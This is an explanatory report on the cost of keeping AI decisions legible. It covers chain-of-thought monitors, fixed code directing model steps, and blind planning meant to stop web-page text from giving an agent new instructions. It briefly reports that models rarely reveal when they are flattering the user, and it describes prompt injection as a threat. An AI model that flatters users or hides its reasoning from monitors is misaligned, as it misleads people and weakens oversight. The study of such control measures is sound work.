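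Before they answer, many current models write out their reasoning at length in ordinary language, which is called a chain of thought. Unlike a translation, this text helps produce the answer, because the model uses what it has already written. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much the chain of thought reveals. Monitorability here means how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

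OpenAI used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In some, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those given only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low in one test of whether models reveal that they are flattering the user.

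A larger model does more calculation for every token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without putting it into words. OpenAI trained a series of models spanning two orders of magnitude of training computation and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation per answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

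In a made-up example, a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and writes 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units in total. A small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 20,000 tokens to do equally well, or 20,000 units in total, so the tax is 100%.

OpenAI also expresses the tax as a loss of capability. With 20,000 units, the large model in the example could write 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000 and would probably do better than the small one. OpenAI says the capability lost in such comparisons is small and the gain in monitorability is much larger. The size of the tax depends on which two models a developer compares and how long each one reasons.

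OpenAI's comparison leaves out the added waiting time. If the small model in the example writes tokens five times as fast as the large one, it still takes four times as long to answer. That might not matter for a loan application, but it would for a customer waiting on the phone. OpenAI also trained each model only once and measured capability only on mathematics, science and coding, so the tax on other work could be different.

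There may be ways to get informative reasoning with a smaller safety tax. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, and letting the monitor read the new reasoning, improved monitorability. Developers can limit the extra computation by asking these questions only in cases that look suspicious. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that makes the chain of thought retain more information about the eventual output. This training improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks. If it doesn't reduce capability, developers could keep the larger model and avoid much of the tax.

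OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which of these could hold decision authority?

No current method turns a leading language model into a legible component. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model with sparse weights, or to interpret an existing one fully with their method. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which was released in 2020. Even then, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they accept that some abilities may have no simple description. A few lines of ordinary code can already perform the tasks that people have traced so far, such as matching quotation marks. Code is the better choice for holding decision authority over those tasks, because it takes less computation to run and can be read in minutes.

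Checkable answers offer more in the limited set of cases where a short, readable program can check every step of a solution, because that program can then hold decision authority. It accepts solutions that pass, even if an opaque model wrote them, and defers the rest. This works for arithmetic and formal proofs but mostly not for lending, because no program can check whether an applicant will repay. The verifiers in the prover-verifier games are neural networks, so they don't qualify as legible components.

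A monitor might read the chain of thought behind a refusal and veto the decision before the bank sends the letter. The language model would still choose among the decisions the monitor allows, and a monitor that is also a language model would add a second opaque decision-maker. A person could do the monitoring instead, but that would take time and money, as other human review does.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models get larger. For now, a developer who wants to use a leading language model and keep decisions legible has to place decision authority outside the model.

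## What does it cost when written code directs the work and models fill in the steps?

When written code directs the work, it chooses each step and calls a model only for bounded ones, such as translating a piece of a program or finding a button on a screen. If a task has a known procedure, this can be done with little loss of accuracy, and each run is usually much cheaper. The loss is larger on long jobs, and even on short ones a model in control sometimes completes slightly more of the work.

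### Translating old software

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) reports an unusually clean comparison between written code and a model controlling the steps. The task was to translate programs into Python from COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still rely on. The programs came from a public test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines. The models, prompts and tools stayed the same throughout, and only the control of the steps changed.

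In one version, fixed code applies the model's translation, validates it and runs the tests, always in that order. The model writes the Python but can't choose a tool, start a retry or declare the job finished. In the other version, the model makes all of these choices and can read files, fetch web pages and run commands in any order.

| Model | Tests passed on average, fixed code | Tests passed on average, model in control | Runs passing every test, fixed code | Runs passing every test, model in control |
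|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

The paper's abstract says that fixed code did not reduce translation quality, which is true of the average share of tests passed. But the share of runs that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points lower under fixed code. The abstract doesn't mention this drop, which is the safety tax in this experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9.8% of runs under fixed code did not pass every test, compared with 8.2% when the model was in control, an increase of about 20%. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the increase was 43%.

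The two measures conflict because failed runs under fixed code failed fewer of their tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average failed run failed about 35% of its tests under fixed code and about 44% under the model's control. (These figures are the share of failed tests divided by the share of failed runs.) The other two models show the same pattern. Fixed code also did better in the worst tenth of runs, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. A bank that won't use a translation until it passes every test should care most about full passes. If its programmers will repair the translations anyway, it may prefer more failed translations that are each closer to working.

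Fixed code was also much cheaper. The model in control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. For programs that read and write files in sequence, each successful translation cost more than $140 with the model in control and about $40 under fixed code. The bank could spend some of that saving on second attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap in full passes would close if about one in six failed translations succeeded on a second attempt. That seems achievable, but Lwin and Kumar didn't test it, and some programs may fail every time.

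The differences in average accuracy are too small to mean much. In the paper's final test counts, the Python translations pass more tests than the original COBOL programs, but a perfect translation would pass the same number because it would reproduce the original's failures. The gap in full passes is better evidence because it is larger and in the same direction for all three models. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones might manage the steps better or need less direction.

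### Procedures written by experts

When code directs the work, someone has to write the fixed procedure. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company Alibaba in which experts write the procedure as code and a language model handles bounded steps within it. The researchers tested it on 1,000 travel requests. For example, the code keeps a list of restaurants already in the plan, and the model chooses only from the others.

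This system met every requirement on 35.56% of requests, compared with 18.00% for a Google planner in which several model-driven agents work together. Both used Claude Sonnet 4. The system broke common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, 11 times, compared with 275 for Google's planner. But it broke the travellers' own requirements, such as a budget limit, 336 times, compared with 265 for Google's planner. Code reliably enforces only the rules written into it, and the experts had written code mainly for the common-sense rules. Qiu and colleagues expect that adding checks for the travellers' requirements would close the gap.

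The advantage could come from the experts' knowledge as well as from the code's control. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues put the same rules into the other systems' prompts and ran a test on 100 requests. The coded procedure still scored 37.2, compared with 24.5 for the best alternative. But the paper defines this score as the average of two rates that were about 93% and 50% in the main test, which would give roughly 71. This mismatch makes the size of the remaining advantage uncertain. The advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coded procedure scored 40% and Google's planner 35%, a much smaller gap than with Claude Sonnet 4.

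Alibaba also uses such procedures in its own operations. One diagnoses servers that run out of memory. To find the cause, it has to copy the server's memory, which briefly freezes the server. The code blocks this step until the server has stopped handling users' requests. Before the company added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved freezing a server still in use, and afterwards there were none. The average time from an alert to a draft report fell from about 30 minutes of manual work to five minutes, and an engineer reviews every draft. These figures come from company records, not a controlled experiment. The time saved is relative to manual work, so it doesn't measure the safety tax, which would require a comparison with an unrestricted agent.

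The procedures are fairly short. The one for memory failures has 332 lines, and one for staff leave requests has 87. Of 53 procedures that staff wrote with help from an AI agent, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue. Most of the others failed because the business rules contradicted each other or needed a new kind of step. Resolving such contradictions is part of the development tax, though the company might have had to do it anyway.

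### Turning an agent's work into a program

A model can also write the procedure after doing the task once. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, developed a method for office tasks that people repeat many times. One of their examples is a request to make the background of every slide in a presentation blue. The method has five steps:

1. An agent attempts the task by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The attempt doesn't have to succeed.
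2. A language model turns the record of the attempt into a program. It removes dead ends, replaces screen coordinates with descriptions such as "File menu", and turns details that may change, such as a date, into variables.
3. The program runs up to five times from a fresh start, and two model-based judges check each run. One inspects the files and settings at the end. The other compares the screen before and after every step to find where a run first went wrong.
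4. If a run fails, the agent takes over from that point and tries to finish the task. A coding model then rewrites the program, using the judges' diagnosis and a summary of what the agent did.
5. The cycle repeats until every run passes or the method has used its five rounds.

In the slide example, the first program pressed a keyboard shortcut that should have selected every slide, but only the first slide turned blue. A judge reported that the shortcut had no visible effect. The repaired program edits the presentation file directly and succeeded in all three final runs.

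Suh and colleagues tested the method on 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software (OSWorld) and 169 in scientific software (ScienceBoard). They ran each finished program three times and compared it with an agent that started afresh each time. All-of-three success is the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | One run, agent | One run, program | All of three, agent | All of three, program | Agent's cost per run, relative to program |
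|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 217 times |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 53.6% | 34.6% | 50.4% | 67 times |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 48.7% | 29.6% | 42.6% | 65 times |
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% | 15 times |

On OSWorld with Claude Opus 5, the program's tax is 1.2 points on a single run, or about 5% more failures. If the task has to succeed three times in a row, the tax is negative, with about 11% fewer failures.

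This reversal happens because the program behaves almost the same way every time. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks. On average, it will succeed three times in a row on about 73% of them (0.9³ = 0.729). A program that always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth scores 90% whether each task is run once or three times. For a monthly report, the program is more useful, because staff can learn which task it fails and do that one themselves.

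Consistency doesn't guarantee success. Suh and colleagues also converted agents' attempts into programs without the repair cycle. On OSWorld with Claude Opus 5, these programs were just as consistent, but their all-of-three success rate was only 45.2%. With the repair cycle, 62 of the 356 cases in which the agent had failed all three initial attempts ended with a program that succeeded three times out of three.

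The comparison gives the program some advantages. The program had up to five rounds of practice on the same task, while the agent kept nothing from one run to the next. On ScienceBoard, the paper's table of settings also lists a step limit for programs that is 5 or 16 times the agent's, depending on the model, so OSWorld is the fairer test.

The programs also transferred only partly to new versions of a task. In another test, Suh and colleagues built each program from variants of a task and then ran it on the original. The programs succeeded in all three runs on 55% of tasks when the variants differed from the original in details of the request, and on 60% when they differed in the computer's starting state. An agent had solved each original task at least once, so none was impossible.

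### When the program pays for itself

Building a program costs money before it saves any. If construction costs C, a run by the agent costs a, and a run by the program costs p, then the program breaks even after

n = C / (a − p)

runs. On ScienceBoard with Claude Opus 5, construction cost $5.68 on average. The agent cost 52 cents per run and the program 0.79 cents, so the break-even point is 5.68 / (0.52 − 0.0079), or about 11 runs. After 100 runs, the total is about $6.50 with the program and $52 with the agent. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent was already cheap at 8 cents per run, so breaking even took about 27 runs.

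A program pays for itself sooner when the agent it replaces is expensive. On OSWorld, the agent with Claude Opus 5 cost about $2.09 per run and the program about one cent. At those prices, a program that cost $6.50 to build would pay for itself after a little over three runs, consistent with the paper's lowest break-even figure of 3.1. Recovering the construction time takes more runs. The programs took between 33 and 49 minutes to build on average and recovered that time after 9 to 17 runs.

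These figures leave out the cost of having a person read the program. If a reviewer paid $50 an hour spends one hour on it, the construction cost on ScienceBoard with Claude Opus 5 rises to $55.68 and the break-even point to about 109 runs. A task that the bank performs every day would reach that point in less than four months, but a monthly report would take nine years, and the software will probably change before then. A company that only wants to save money can skip the review, but then nobody has checked what the program will do, and that check was the safety reason for using a program.

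### Longer workflows

The results were worse on tasks that take skilled people more than an hour on average. Suh and colleagues tried 107 of these with Claude Opus 5. In a single run, the agent fully completed 28.0% and the program 17.5%, over a third fewer. The program was again more consistent, but it still completed fewer tasks in all three runs, 16.8% compared with 22.4% for the agent. The gap was larger when the researchers gave partial credit.

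The agents' recorded attempts averaged 158 steps, and the resulting programs averaged 970 lines. Suh and colleagues attribute the loss to converting attempts into programs. An agent can read a number from the screen when it needs it, but the program has to recompute every such value, and each computation can introduce a mistake. The programs cost only an estimated 3 to 8 cents per run in model calls, so a company could still prefer them for the long tasks they do solve, though it would need the agent or a person for the rest.

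### Readable programs for control and games

Code can also direct a machine or a game character that has to choose a new action many times a second. Researchers call the rule that picks the action a policy, and usually train a neural network to serve as one. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, instead learn policies in the form of short programs. In one standard test, a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Their program for this is a single rule, which pushes left if

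−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0

and right otherwise. Position and velocity describe the cart, and the other two terms describe the pole. The rule gets the maximum score of 500, as the neural network does, so here the tax is zero.

Scores drop on other tasks, and the size of the drop depends on how the researchers obtain the program. One approach is to train a neural network and then fit a decision tree that imitates it. This didn't lower the score on the pole task, but the score fell from 0.97 to 0.55 in a small puzzle where the player has to fetch a key and open a door, and from 283 to 164 in a simulated Moon landing.

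Another approach trains many candidate programs together, and the policy is a mixture of them all, weighted by probability. Training can improve this mixture gradually, which it can't do with a single program's structure. At the end, the method keeps only the most probable program. If that program has a probability of 60%, the other 40% of the mixture is lost. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, discarding the other programs lowered the score from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224.

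Hu and colleagues reduce this loss by pushing the mixture towards one program during training. They penalise its entropy,

H = −Σ P(i) log P(i)

where P(i) is the probability of program i. The entropy is zero when one program has all the probability, and the share that gets discarded at the end can't be larger than H. With this change, the final program scored 0.95 on the door puzzle, 260 on the Moon landing and 220 in the maze. It was therefore close to the neural network on the first two.

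In the maze, the single readable program did far better than the neural network, which scored −657. But Hu and colleagues note that such tasks are hard for the standard training method they used for the network, so the negative tax may only reflect a weak baseline. The unrestricted mixture of programs scored 363, so choosing a single readable program instead clearly lowered the score.

Most of the evidence in this area comes from toy problems like these. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, learned logical rules for chess from 1,297 moves by beginners and found that the rules imitated beginners better than random play did. The test included two chess engines as baselines, but it measured imitation of beginners, not playing strength. The researchers also learned programs for six small grid puzzles, but compared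 them only with programs from another program-learning method. Neither test shows how much worse readable rules play than a neural network. Researchers in this area also rarely test whether people understand the programs. Hu and colleagues leave that to future work and warn that people may trust a policy too much because its code is easy to read.

Scheduling is closer to a real industrial use. In a factory, each job must pass through several machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as soon as possible. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) learned short programs that choose among five traditional rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. The programs base this choice on five summary measures, such as the share of machines that are free. They limited the programs to four levels of conditions because people find longer ones hard to understand.

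On all 16 sets of test problems, these programs produced shorter schedules than a neural network that chose among the same five rules. The best neural methods, which build or improve the schedule directly, beat the programs on 13 of the 16 sets. The largest gap was 3.1 points, or a schedule about 3% longer. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues trained a new program for each problem and took the other methods' results from earlier papers. A conventional optimisation solver with up to an hour per problem beat the programs and the neural methods on 15 of the 16 sets.

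Google uses a short rule found by AI to assign jobs to machines in its data centres every day. The rule came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and revise programs and automatic tests select the best ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average, and that engineers benefit from being able to read and debug it. The search that produced the rule was opaque, but the rule itself makes the decisions. The 0.7% is measured against Google's earlier practice, so it shows that a readable rule can bring a large gain, but it doesn't measure the safety tax relative to an opaque scheduler.

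### How decisions leak back to the model

A program can have formal authority over every step while a model determines most of what happens. In the method of Suh and colleagues, the program can use a model to check whether the screen meets a condition, such as "slide is solid blue", and branch on the result. A reader can see both branches in advance but can't tell from the code which one the program will take. Another neural network determines where to click when the program specifies the "File menu".

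The code still limits what can happen. A program with three yes-or-no checks and no loops has at most eight paths, and a reviewer can examine them all. With 20 checks, there could be more than a million. The limit is also weaker if the model supplies more than a yes or a no. If the model fills in the amount and recipient of a payment, even a program with only one path can send any sum to anyone.

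In customs classification, a fixed sequence of steps can still leave much of the decision to the model. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns products to customs codes in six fixed stages. The model never chooses the next stage, but it ranks the candidate codes within the stages. The system chose the wrong four-digit code for 158 of 632 products. In 102 of those cases, the correct code was on the shortlist, but the model ranked another one higher. The written procedure controls the order of the work, but the model's rankings still largely determine how much duty an importer pays. Each result quotes the customs rules, so an officer can at least check it.

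Game-playing systems can be designed with more or less of this leakage. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, use readable rules to select skills and neural networks to carry them out. In a submarine game, the rules determine whether the agent fights, rescues divers or surfaces for air. Four rules are enough, while an earlier system whose rules determined every movement needed 16. The four-rule agents rescued more divers than purely neural ones and had competitive scores.

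In one version of the system, exactly one rule applies at a time, so a reader can predict which skill the agent will use. In another, several rules can apply at once, and a neural network chooses among the skills they allow. Emunds and colleagues recommend the stricter version if interpretability matters most, and say it didn't reduce performance. A network still steers the submarine in both versions, so a reader can predict from the rules that the agent will surface, but not whether it will hit something on the way up.

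A neural safety check gives a model another decision to make. Suh and colleagues had a model check each action that would change something on the computer, and block it if the screen didn't look as the program expected. When they started programs from altered states, one model let through 17 of the 24 actions that should have been blocked. Another let through six, but it also interrupted 9% to 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting. After a block, a company can send the task to a person or back to the agent. Sending it back to the agent gives the opaque model decision authority in the situations the program wasn't written for, much as XGBoost had with the deferred kidneys.

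Length can make a program illegible even if it contains no neural checks. A careful reader could read Alibaba's 332 lines in an afternoon, but the 970-line programs for long office tasks are much harder, especially because a model wrote them. In the OSWorld programs built with GPT-5.6 Terra, 99.9% of the actions that change something had no comment explaining why. Suh and colleagues later had a model add comments, mainly to help the neural safety check. A reviewer who relied on those comments would be trusting a model's explanation of the code's purpose.

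## Do these estimates carry over to open-ended work by agents?

The estimates carry over only partly. The low figures so far come mostly from tasks whose inputs or steps people knew beforehand, and the loss is much larger when a program has to be ready before anyone knows what the agent will encounter. The main exception is work that a small program can check, because that program can hold decision authority while an opaque model does everything else.

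### Planning without seeing the screen

The most direct test comes from Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who wanted to stop text on a web page from giving an agent new instructions. A language model called the planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent takes its first action. The planner never sees the screen. While the program runs, it uses a second model to check the screen, for example to locate a button or detect whether a cookie notice is open. The program then follows the branch that the planner wrote for that result. Because a person could read the whole program before it starts, the test also measures how much performance an agent loses when every possible step must be written in advance.

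The programs have to be long. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use named functions such as "send email", the average plan made 4.9 tool calls and had 3.7 branches. On OSWorld, the desktop tasks that Suh and colleagues also used, the average was 41.1 calls, 39.7 branches and 213 lines. Part of the difference came from telling the planner to observe the screen, verify what it shows and only then act. Without that advice, OSWorld plans averaged 19.8 calls but rarely worked. With one attempt per task on a set of 60, the planner solved 4 tasks without the advice and 25 with it.

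One task, "browse the natural products database", starts on drugs.com. The right page is several clicks away, under a list of drug categories. A planner that can't see the site tends to leave it and search the web for a different natural products database from its training data. An ordinary agent can click a likely link, look at the result and go back if the page is wrong.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. The tasks are those Claude had already solved in one attempt as an ordinary agent, so the unrestricted score is 100% by construction. With one attempt per task, the restricted system solved 31 of the 109, or 28.4%.

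Choosing the tasks this way exaggerates the loss. The ordinary agent would probably fail some of the 109 if it tried them again, and the set leaves out every task that only the restricted system can solve. Results for a small model called UI-TARS suggest that the second problem is serious. On one attempt, the restricted system solved 25 of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, but 51 of all 339 tasks that a script could score. About half of its successes were therefore on tasks that UI-TARS had failed. Over the full set it solved 51 tasks to UI-TARS's 60, a loss of 15%. (The paper reports a gain for this model, but only by comparing three attempts with one.)

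The restricted system used a planner much stronger than UI-TARS, and Claude has less to gain from such a planner, so Claude's loss over the full set is probably well above 15%, though below the 72% implied by the selected tasks. The baseline was also weak, because Foerster and colleagues stopped the ordinary agent after 15 steps to save time and money. With that limit, Claude scored 37.7% on OSWorld, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

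Programs for recurring office tasks did far better on the same benchmark, losing only 1.2 points on a single run with Claude Opus 5. The two studies used different models, but their programs were also based on different information. Suh and colleagues' programs came from an agent's own attempts at the task, while Foerster and colleagues' planner had only a one-sentence request. A company can keep the safety tax small by letting an agent attempt the task first, but then the opaque model has decision authority on that first attempt, when the task is least familiar.

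The blind plans used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues also tried a looser version in which the planner writes one step at a time and gets answers to yes-or-no questions about the screen. It used 29.6 times as many tokens and solved 20 of the 60 tasks on one attempt, five fewer than the fixed plans. The planner's quality mattered more. In a test of nine planners on 17 tasks, the best solved 12 within five attempts and the worst solved 4, so the loss may shrink as planners improve.

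Even after a person approves a plan, the model that reads the screen still determines much of what happens. On average, 24 of the 40 branches depend on what a neural network reports. As in Suh and colleagues' programs, a neural network also determines where each click lands, and a click could log in or delete data depending on its position. A reviewer can check the plan's steps and their order, but not which path the program will take or what each click will do.

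### Fixed pipelines for repairing software

Fixed code and free agents have been compared on the same tasks for longer in software repair. The usual test is SWE-bench, which gives a system a real bug report from a public project and runs hidden tests on its proposed fix. *Agentless* (2024) introduced a pipeline with three fixed phases, in which a model locates the code to change and writes candidate fixes, then the pipeline tests them and picks one. The model never chooses the next action. The pipeline fixed 32% of the bugs in a smaller version of the benchmark, more than any open-source agent at the time, at a cost of $0.70 per bug.

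Agentless's lead over agents didn't last. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bugs. With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 38.8% and SWE-agent, an early agent, fixed 23.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless reached 50.8%, but by then the better agents scored between 49% and 53%.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for the next generation of models, each run both ways on SWE-bench Verified:

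| Model | Fixed pipeline | Agent | Agent's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 13.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | 22.5 |

The tax is negative for the weakest agent and over 20 points for the strongest. With Claude Sonnet 4, the pipeline left 82% more bugs unfixed than the agent did. When Claude Opus 4 replaced the DeepSeek model, the pipeline gained 16 points and the agent gained 34, so the pipeline got about half the benefit.

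This comparison is unfair to the pipeline because each model wrote a single patch and no tests, whereas Agentless normally generates many of both. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi-Dev* that a model they trained for pipelines fixed 48.0% of the bugs with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each. If Claude Sonnet 4 gained the same 12 points, its pipeline would reach about 63%, still some 10 points behind the agent. The two Claude agent scores also come from Anthropic, which may have used a better setup.

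Yang and colleagues also found that the two designs can help each other. After further training on 5,000 public records of agents at work, their model fixed 48.6% of the bugs in one attempt as an agent, about the same as its single-patch pipeline score. They think skills from pipeline training, such as finding the faulty file, are a good foundation for a free agent. This finding is useful to developers, but the model makes the decisions in the resulting system.

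By 2026, agents were scoring much higher. The survey lists 82.6% for GPT-5.5 and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, both using a program of about 100 lines that leaves most of the orchestration to the model. It has no Agentless result for either model, so the current tax on this benchmark is unknown. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) also notes that OpenAI has warned of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the benchmark's bugs or their fixes in training. Contamination could help a pipeline as well as an agent, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

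Other kinds of programming work show a similar pattern. In *OmniCode* (2026), SWE-agent beat Aider, a pipeline-based tool, on most languages and task types when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks included writing tests and responding to a reviewer's comments, and Aider remained competitive only on simpler ones. But Rombaut (2026) points out in *Inside the Scaffold* that Aider is designed for a human user to find the relevant files, so its results in a test without one partly reflect the user's absence.

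Agents still often fail at less defined work. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can discover bugs in interactive software, with up to eight hours for each of 200 tasks. The best agent passed 59.0%, and nine of the fifteen passed fewer than half. The agents almost never broke a working feature, but they often missed the bug. A fixed pipeline would need instructions on where to look, and agents find it hard to work that out.

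### Do stronger models need less structure?

If structure only made up for weak models, stronger ones would gain less and less from it, and the tax on fixed procedures would keep rising. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the first half of this idea on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each worked in three ways:

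- as a free agent that alternates between thinking and acting
- in three roles, with a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress
- in two phases, with a written plan first and then its execution

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least affected by the arrangement. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst arrangement was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model was affected the most. Opus got 56% right as a free agent and 84% with the three roles.

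These figures leave out runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the 28-point gap. The free agents also had different tools: they had a web browser instead of a search tool, and they had no text editor. Some of the difference may therefore not be due to structure. The benefit also varied between companies' models. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the harder questions was only 6 points.

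The study is evidence that structure can still help strong models, which weakens the argument that every constraint on a strong model must reduce its performance. It is not evidence that legible components can take over from models, because models write the plans, carry them out and rate the progress in every arrangement, so no readable rule decides anything.

Two other experiments gave written code a small share of the authority. In *XFlow* (2026), a programmed workflow around an otherwise free agent raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%, or 12 more bugs fixed out of 500. The workflow was meant to enforce steps, such as running the relevant tests, that agents tend to forget during long jobs even when instructed to do them.

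*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) found no such gain for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on tasks in a command-line terminal. Simple rules triggered a reminder to change approach after repeated failures and sent the agent back to check its work if it tried to finish without checking. The pass rate was 73.0% with or without the rules, and the rules made each attempt 1.24 times as expensive. Without the rules, the agent's work passed 87% of the time when it asked to finish, so most of the extra checks would have covered work that was already correct. With only 21 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as XFlow's.

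Most systems lie between a fixed pipeline and a free agent. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven mainly use a free loop, while 11 combine several forms of control. For these systems, the useful measurement is the tax on each decision reserved for code. Fixing every step can lower performance by 20 points, but a rule about when the agent may stop seems to lower it only a little.

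### Why small losses may not stay small

One reason to expect a higher tax on open-ended tasks is that nobody can list in advance the situations an agent will face. If three things could happen at each of ten steps, a plan with a separate path for every combination would need 59,049 paths. Good programs avoid much of this branching by reacting to the current situation, whatever came before it. The rule "if a cookie notice is open, close it" works at any step, and Foerster and colleagues put routines like this into their planner's instructions. The number of rules therefore depends on the number of kinds of situation, which can be far smaller than the number of combinations.

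A program will still meet unfamiliar situations, and long tasks make them hard to avoid. Suppose a program has a 98% chance of being able to handle each step, independently of the other steps. It would finish a 50-step task without help only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰) and defer at least once on the other 64% of tasks. The kidney rules deferred 6.5% of their cases, which is manageable because each kidney needs only one decision. At the same rate per step, almost every long task would depend on a person or an opaque model at some point.

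Errors compound in the same way. If every step has to succeed and each succeeds with probability p, then a task with n steps succeeds with probability

pⁿ

Over 50 steps, the chance that the whole task succeeds is 61% if p = 0.99 and 36% if p = 0.98. A tax of one point per step becomes a tax of 25 points on the whole task, and the number of failures rises by about 60%. Someone who measured the tax on single steps, as most studies of prediction do, would call it negligible.

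The formula assumes that no error is ever repaired, which is too pessimistic. If an agent recovers from a share r of its errors, the chance of getting past each step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

Starace's data give a rough idea of r. On the harder GAIA questions, free agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the three-role arrangement. If we use these rates as r in the example, the free agent with p = 0.99 completes 73% of 50-step tasks and the structured system with p = 0.98 completes 65%. The gap falls from 25 points to 8. This is only an illustration, because Starace's rates describe whole attempts rather than single errors, and the two arrangements had different tools. Still, it shows that a design's recovery rate can matter as much as its error rate.

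Some failures don't come from compounding errors. A program without models either works on a given input or doesn't, so its fiftieth step adds no new chance of a random mistake. In Vats's runs without rules, 10 of 17 failures happened because the agent ran out of time or budget.

The evidence on long tasks still suggests that the tax grows with task length. On the office tasks that take skilled people more than an hour, the program fully completed over a third fewer than the agent. The recorded attempts averaged 158 steps, and an extra loss of 0.3% per step would produce that difference. This is consistent with compounding but doesn't prove it, because there are other possible causes, such as the difficulty of converting a long attempt into code.

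The argument that noisy outcomes let simple models match complex ones is also weaker for open-ended work. Luck affects who repays a loan, but it has little effect on whether a software patch passes its tests, so if a free agent is better at finding the right patch, its full advantage will appear in the results. However, bugs and errands can often be handled in several acceptable ways, and one of them may be simple enough for a short program, as the COBOL experiment suggests for work with a standard procedure.

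### A rising baseline

Even an accurate measurement of the tax can soon be out of date, because the tax depends on the best unrestricted system available, which can change quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

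Suppose a company had built a legible system in October 2025 that also completed 2.5% of these projects. Its tax would have been zero then, but the same unchanged system would now have a tax of 38.8 points. The baseline matters even at a single date. Anthropic's announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so measuring against either would roughly halve the tax.

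A legible design can improve as models do. If fixed code calls a model for each step, the developer can swap in a better model, and if a model writes the program, a better model may write a better one. In the COBOL experiment, fixed code stayed close to the free agent with all three models. In software repair, the pipeline got about half of the improvement from newer models, probably because much of what those models had learned was how to explore, try something and react to the result, which a fixed pipeline gives them little chance to do.

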